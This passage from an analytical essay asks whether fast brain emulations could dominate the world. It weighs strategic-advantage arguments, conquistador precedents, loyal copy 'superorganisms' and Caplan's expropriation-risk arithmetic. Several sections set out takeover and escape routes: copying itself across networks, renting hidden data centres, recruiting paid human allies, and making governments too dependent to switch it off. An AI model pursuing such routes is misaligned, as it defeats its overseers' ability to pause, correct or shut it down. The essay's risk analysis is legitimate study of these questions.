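Animals show the same tendency less strongly. In Save the Elephants' *Not so fast*, the biologist Heather More reports that reflexes take about 17 times longer in the largest land mammals than in the smallest, although an elephant is roughly 100 times as long as a shrew. Her colleague Max Donelan suggests in the university's announcement, also titled *Not so fast* (2018), that large animals may compensate by predicting the consequences of their movements. A fast emulation in a big robot could do the same, because it would have plenty of time to plan each step.

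But planning wouldn't make the arm move any faster. An owner of ordinary factories would do better to run many emulations at human speed, or have one fast emulation direct hundreds of robots in turn. Running an emulation faster would speed up its manual work only if its machines were small enough to move faster too.

A body 1.7 millimetres tall would weigh less than a tenth of a milligram and could not lift a brick. But a billion such bodies would weigh as much as one person. Because each could repeat its movements 1,000 times as often as a person, together they could handle about 1,000 times as much material in a day. They would also give off about 1,000 times as much heat per kilogram.

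Forethought expects very small machines to bring the fastest growth, with doubling times of days or weeks. It points out that populations of fruit flies can double in days and those of rats in about six weeks. But flies and rats grow by eating food that other organisms have made, whereas tiny machines would have to refine their own metals and make their own chips, or depend on larger and slower factories for both. Engineers have not yet built a machine of any size that can refine its own metals, make its own chips and copy itself.

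## Whether emulations could overpower everyone else

Bostrom says a project has a decisive strategic advantage if it is far enough ahead, in technology and whatever else matters, to dominate the world. Being the best at one important thing isn't enough. For example, the Netherlands couldn't take over the world with ASML's chip-making machines, because it relies on other countries for parts, customers and defence.

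Emulations could also end up in control without any one group having such an advantage, since many rival groups could between them take whatever ordinary people owned. In either case, control might actually belong to a human who owned emulations that followed instructions.

### From a lead in thought to a lead in power

To dominate everyone else, a group of faster-thinking emulations must meet four conditions. Its lead must last long enough in calendar time. It must be able to act on its ideas outside the computer. Its members must want the same thing. It must also survive while other people control its hardware, electricity and repairs.

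A project that is six months ahead of its nearest rival has 500 subjective years to itself at k = 1,000. This lead may not be decisive, because most of those years are useful only for work that needs nothing but thinking. The rival can also start from whatever the leader has published, sold or failed to guard. If the rival's emulations run equally fast, the leader's relative advantage shrinks over time. One calendar year after the rival starts, the leader has done 1,500 years of work and the rival has done 1,000.

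A lead in production can last longer, because growth compounds. Suppose a project begins with 1% of the world's output while everyone else's output doubles every 15 years. If the project doubles its output every month, as Hanson assumes, it will produce as much as the rest of the world in just under seven months. If it doubles its output every year, it will need about seven years, which gives governments time to regulate it, copy it or shut it down.

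Bostrom's case for a single dominant project also depends on how the leader's head start compares with the speed of the transition. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, he argues that if machines go from human level to far beyond it within days, the leading project will probably finish before any other begins. If the change takes decades, several projects will probably advance together. Past races give some idea of typical leads. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union. A project with a four-month lead would have 16 times its rival's output if output doubles every month, but only 26% more if it doubles every year.

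On hardware like that of 2026, the first emulations would be too slow and too few to gain a sudden lead, so rivals would have years to respond. Bostrom's argument is stronger if computers are already plentiful when the first emulation is completed.

The leader also has to want to use its lead. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not try to subdue everyone else. Bostrom suggests that human leaders hold back because they are unsure of winning, their colleagues disagree, and more wealth matters less to them once they are rich. He suspects that an AI might have none of these reasons. Emulations would probably have all of them, since they would think like people.

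Planning a struggle for power is also harder than proving a theorem, because it depends on how other people react. Sotala discusses the argument that forecast errors grow with time, so looking further ahead can take exponentially more measurements. If errors double every week, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a forecast by only ten weeks, and thinking faster doesn't provide those measurements. Sotala replies that humans may be far from the limits of prediction. A fast mind would also depend less on long forecasts, because it could change its plans quickly. In the three hours a government took to assemble a crisis committee, an emulation at k = 1,000 would have four subjective months to reconsider.

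### Living on other people's hardware

An emulation's hosts can switch it off or pause it. A pause reduces its speed factor to zero, so it can do nothing until somebody restarts it. If an operator takes an hour to cut the power, an emulation with a speed factor of 1,000 has about 42 subjective days to prepare an appeal, but the operator can hear at most an hour of it.

Escaping over a network would be slow. An emulation that can learn is about 5 petabytes, which would take more than four and a half days to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, and the hosts might well notice. The emulation would also need some 20,000 unused graphics processors at the other end, on the 2026 hardware estimate. A more compact brain model would be easier to move and hide.

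Large computers also need constant attention. When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 graphics processors, its engineers counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to hardware faults. An emulation on a computer of similar size could run on spare processors for a while, but it would eventually need somebody to replace parts and maintain the cooling.

In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski argues against the idea that a clever machine would simply get its way. He imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could study the cat for years but couldn't make it go in if it didn't want to. Cegłowski says a mind on a server would similarly depend on persuading people to do what it wanted.

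Cegłowski is right that the emulations would need people's help, but people are much easier to recruit than the cat in his Hawking example, because they will work for pay. Emulations could earn money by legal work, hire staff through a company, and rent a second data centre in another country. The countries hosting them might also come to depend on them. If emulated workers ran a country's banks, hospitals and power grid, its government would hesitate to switch them off.

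Many of these obstacles disappear if the hosts side with the emulations. A government that owned both the emulations and the data centres would protect and repair them, and the conflict would then be between that government and others.

### Whom the emulations would face

One project's emulations would face opponents who had none only if that project kept the technology to itself. Once others knew how to emulate a brain, they could scan their own experts, and a thief who obtained the first project's files could run the same emulations. In arguments about fast minds, the comparison is often with people who have only their own brains, which assumes that one project has a monopoly.

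The defenders would probably have AI systems too. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon says that whole brain emulation is "not a stable resting point", though it might help people build safe AI. If designed AI systems soon surpassed emulations, a lead in emulation would be valuable only until then, though it might still determine who built those systems first.

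Emulations would have their largest advantage over ordinary people who had no machines on their side. Their advantage over a civilisation with its own emulations would be much smaller and would depend mostly on which side had more computers, factories and allies.

### Copies that act as one

A single project could not dominate the world if its members kept quarrelling. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) explains how copying might prevent such quarrels. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

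To create a group of emulations it could trust, an organisation would first test a candidate's loyalty with psychological examinations, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. It would then save the candidate to a file and make as many copies as it needed. It would delete each copy after a short period of work and start a new one from the same file, so that no copy lived long enough to change its mind.

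Shulman thinks some people would accept these terms. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer favoured the view that the person would die. Someone who held the first view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion the way soldiers accept the risk of death.

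Competition would favour such groups. A superorganism could save a copy of a worker at peak alertness and run it afresh for each short task, getting several times as much work out of the same computers. If wages had fallen to the cost of running an emulation, even a modest advantage would let it outbid everyone else for hardware. A country that allowed superorganisms could gain an economic and military lead over countries that banned them. Shulman adds that such a society might accept terrible losses in a war, because it could replace the dead from saved files.

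The same method could produce billions of like-minded soldiers, officials and police. Shulman imagines assigning one copy to watch each resident. Watching 8.1 billion people this way would take about 160 gigawatts if the copies were as efficient as living brains, which is less than 5% of the world's average electricity output. If they were as efficient as the fastest simulation so far, it would take about 18,000 terawatts, or a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

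A world order with a single highest authority, which Bostrom calls a singleton, might also come about by agreement. Two powers that distrusted each other could form inspection teams with copies loyal to each side, and regularly restore every inspector to a saved state so that none could carry secrets home. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how uploaded minds might evolve in undesirable directions without a singleton, and Shulman thinks emulations would have good reason to cooperate to prevent this.

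### Hanson's rival clans

Hanson expects emulations to form many clans, each made up of copies of one person, that compete with one another under shared laws. He argues in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that loyalty is easier to maintain in small groups than in large ones. A body's cells share their aims more closely than a family's members, and a firm's employees share theirs more closely than a nation's citizens. Copying might make the most efficient group somewhat larger, but Hanson sees no reason for it to grow to include the whole world.

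He also doubts that groups need shared values to cooperate. Property, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains from cooperation, and emulations could agree to the terms of their lives before being copied. A superorganism would still need property law to protect it from other superorganisms, and it could apply the same law among its own members with little extra effort.

Hanson also objects that if an organisation keeps deleting copies and restarting the original, it loses what the copies have learned about their customers, tools and colleagues. If it lets them keep learning, they adapt to different jobs, and there may be no way to merge them again.

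This objection is strong against a superorganism of researchers, who need years of accumulated experience, but weaker against one of guards or inspectors, who can repeat the same short job every day. Resetting therefore seems better suited to holding power than to gaining it. A government that already controlled most of the world's computers could use loyal copies to stay in control, but those copies would have been less help in making the discoveries that put it ahead.

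Identical guards would also share weaknesses, so an argument or a bribe that worked on one would probably work on all of them. Shulman's testing would catch some of these weaknesses, but the testers would have to think of the right argument or bribe before their enemies did.

Neither writer has direct evidence, because no one has ever employed copies of a person. Shulman's argument depends on the ability to copy and reset trusted members, which the creatures and organisations in Hanson's examples lacked. But Shulman shows only that a superorganism would be possible and competitive, not that one would absorb the rest. Several superorganisms with equally loyal members might become equally matched powers.

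### Small groups that conquered large ones

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three striking victories by small groups in the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro reached the much larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized several strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

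Kokotajlo, who writes about AI risk, concludes that a small force can conquer large parts of the world with only a tiny share of the world's resources and modest advantages in technology and cunning. The force doesn't have to be united. Cortés was acting illegally when he conquered Mexico, and during the campaign he had to defeat a Spanish army twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo argues that equipment alone was not enough, because he doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons and training would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the conquistadors had more experience of this kind of conquest than their victims did.

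Historians give local people much more credit. Matthew Restall estimates in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the forces that besieged the Aztec capital. Most of the attackers were Nahuas, like the Aztecs themselves, and many were Aztec subjects. Kokotajlo gives similar figures of about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies. David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Aztec empire would not have collapsed without the Spaniards' Native allies, above all the city-state of Tlaxcala, which had resisted the empire for decades.

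Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary part. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of the capital in 1520 with heavy losses. Macmillan's *The Conquest of Mexico*, part of a history textbook, says the Tlaxcalans sheltered him while he regrouped and got reinforcements. By the final siege he had about twice as many Spaniards as he had landed with. Spain still didn't control Mexico after the capital fell, and Restall counts another 26 years of campaigns.

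Disease also helped the invaders. Smallpox spread through Mexico before the siege, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. After readers raised this point, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption. He dropped that qualification after reading three long histories, and in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* he says his overall opinion has not changed. His best evidence is Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war and faced some enemies with more cannon than he had. But Afonso captured ports rather than empires, and Portugal regularly sent him support.

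The choice of cases also matters. Kokotajlo denies that the conquistadors had many failures for each success. Yet Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander who had come to arrest Cortés, later led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and only four survived. He had similar weapons and came from the same military culture as Cortés, but he found no large army of allies and no rich empire that he could take by seizing its centre.

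The conquests do show that a group can win without being stronger than everyone else combined. Cortés needed only enough strength to be a useful ally to people who already hated the Aztecs, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies. Emulations could try something similar by advising one side in a human conflict until that side could not manage without them.

Emulations would begin with an important disadvantage that Cortés did not have. Their opponents might be able to walk into the building where they run, whereas the Aztecs could not reach Spain. Emulations without robots would also depend on their allies for every physical act, while the conquistadors could fight for themselves.

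### Whether superior thinking is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website for their book, If Anyone Builds It, that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough. They cite human history, in which groups have repeatedly dominated others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning, even though their brains had the same design and size. Emulations would fit this pattern well, since they would share the human brain's design but could be faster or more numerous.

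Yudkowsky and Soares estimate the possible speed advantage by assuming that a computer needs 1,000 transistor operations in a row for each spike of a neuron. A transistor can switch a billion times a second and a neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so the machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. They say the assumption is not a prediction of what a full simulation of a neuron would need. The estimate also leaves out heat and the movement of data, which make a speed factor of 1,000 more plausible for emulations.

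The historical argument also depends on how the winners used their advantages. European states used better ships to expand trade, taxed that trade, and spent the taxes on more ships. A fast mind that stayed inside one computer could similarly use its knowledge to gain more knowledge, but it could not use factories to build more factories.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will have only roughly human abilities. Training the first such system would take so much computing power that, by his calculation, the same computers could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. He argues that a hostile population of that size would threaten civilisation, because it could earn money, recruit human allies and set up a base beyond the reach of the authorities.

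The argument about motives and allies also applies to emulations, but the calculation of how many copies could run does not. People would make an emulation by scanning a brain, so they wouldn't need a giant training computer that could later run the copies. If each emulation needed 20,000 graphics processors, 300 million emulations would need about 150,000 times the world's 2026 stock of AI processors. Karnofsky's scenario would become possible with emulations only after hardware became vastly cheaper, and by then other groups would probably have plenty of it too.

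In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace says she knows of no reason to think that a difference in intelligence must eventually outweigh any difference in starting resources. She also argues that humans did not come to dominate other animals through individual cleverness. A person alone in the wilderness has little power, and most of what people can do comes from knowledge and tools that others have passed on.

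Cegłowski makes a similar point with Australia's campaign against emus in the 1930s. Soldiers with machine guns failed to destroy the birds, which scattered whenever the shooting started. This is weak evidence about control of the world, because the emus survived without gaining power over anyone, and they survived because the soldiers had a small budget and soon gave up.

Grace's argument is harder to dismiss. Unlike a person alone in the wilderness, an emulation begins with all the knowledge in human libraries, but its opponents have that knowledge too, along with the mines, ports, armies and power stations. Thinking faster helps most when two sides have similar resources. A side with almost nothing except thought must first get resources from people who may refuse to give them up.

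### A small risk in every generation

Even if no clan of emulations ever dominated the others, the clans might agree to seize what humans own. Hanson hopes they wouldn't. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson suggests that ordinary humans could live on their investments, as retirees do. Workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because this would endanger the legal and financial system on which everyone depends, and partly because workers have personal ties to retirees.

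Caplan replies that emulations would live through millennia in each human year. If every generation of emulations had just a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he says, the chance in one human year would be around 40%. This implies about 100 generations a year, since 1 − 0.995^100 is 39.4%. Over a two-year emulation era, the chance rises to 63%.

The result depends heavily on the length of a generation. A hundred generations of 25 years take 2,500 subjective years, which requires k = 2,500.

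| Speed and length of generation | Generations in a calendar year | Chance of expropriation in that year |
|---|---|---|
| k = 2,500, 25 years | 100 | 39% |
| k = 1,000, 25 years | 40 | 18% |
| k = 1,000, 100 years | 10 | 5% |

The last row matches the low end of Hanson's estimate of how long an emulation's useful career lasts, if each generation is replaced only when its members retire.

Caplan chose 0.5% for illustration. If a generation lasts 25 years, that amounts to one expropriation every 5,000 years, so it isn't obviously too high. Governments in Russia and China expropriated landowners within the past 110 years or so. But each of those expropriations happened in a single country, whereas Caplan describes a seizure from all of humanity.

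The calculation also assumes that each generation's decision is independent of the others. Suppose the emulations' society has a 1 in 20 chance of being unstable. If it is, each generation carries a 10% risk of expropriation, and otherwise there is no risk. The first generation's risk is still 0.5%, but the total over 100 generations is only about 5%. Decisions might be even more closely linked if each generation started from saved copies of the same people, since someone who refused to rob humanity the first time would probably refuse again in similar circumstances.

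The risk could also change over time. If it fell by 5% from one generation to the next as laws and habits became established, the total risk over 100 generations would be about 9%. If it rose by 2% each generation, as memories of human friends faded and human wealth became more tempting, the total would be 79%. Some obstacles also last a fixed amount of calendar time. If emulations need a year to build robots that can replace human guards and technicians, the first 100 generations will need people, regardless of how many emulations would prefer to do without them.

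In a reply that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson said he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and could say little about what might happen after the em era ended. Caplan asked in response whether his own argument was wrong and, if so, why. The argument's weakest assumptions are that the risk is constant and independent across generations, but relaxing them doesn't eliminate the danger. To keep the total risk below 10% over 200 independent generations, the risk in each would have to be under 0.053%, or about one in 1,900.

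Caplan himself doesn't expect emulations to rebel. His calculation is meant to show where Hanson's assumptions lead. He thinks owners would copy humble workaholics who were content to serve, and that such heavily selected emulations would pose no serious threat even in the long run. Selection could help, since owners would have many candidates and could test each one repeatedly. Caplan also thinks owners could motivate emulations by terror, as Stalin did his nuclear scientists. But terror would give even docile workers a reason to turn against their owners.

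Docility would make emulations safer for their owners than for everyone else. Human soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders, which limits what any ruler can do. A workforce selected for obedience would remove that limit. A reader of Caplan's review worried that a small group would control the emulations from the start and reap the rewards. Hanson replied that control isn't always easy, and pointed to how little control shareholders have over large companies.

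### Five cases

The table below applies the three meanings of "outmatch" (out-thinking, out-researching and overpowering everyone else) to cases with different combinations of speed, number, lead and physical access. In the last row, a project starts with 1% of the world's output, and the lead it needs comes from the growth calculation above.

| Emulations | Lead over rivals | Physical access | How they outmatch others | Main assumption |
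|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at k = 5 | 1 year | rented data centres | not at all | total hours of thought matter more than speed or talent |
| 12,000 varied experts at k = 1,000 | 1 month | computers only | out-think | extra time keeps helping with problems that thought can solve |
| 12,000 varied experts at k = 1,000 | 2 years | many well-equipped laboratories | out-think and out-research | better planning greatly reduces the time spent on experiments |
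| 1 million at k = 1,000, in rival clans | no clan leads | their own factories and power stations | out-think and out-research; together they could overpower unaided humans | the clans stop respecting human property |
| 1 million at k = 1,000, united | 7 months if output doubles monthly, 7 years if yearly | their own factories, chips and power stations | all three | members stay loyal and nobody stops them in time |
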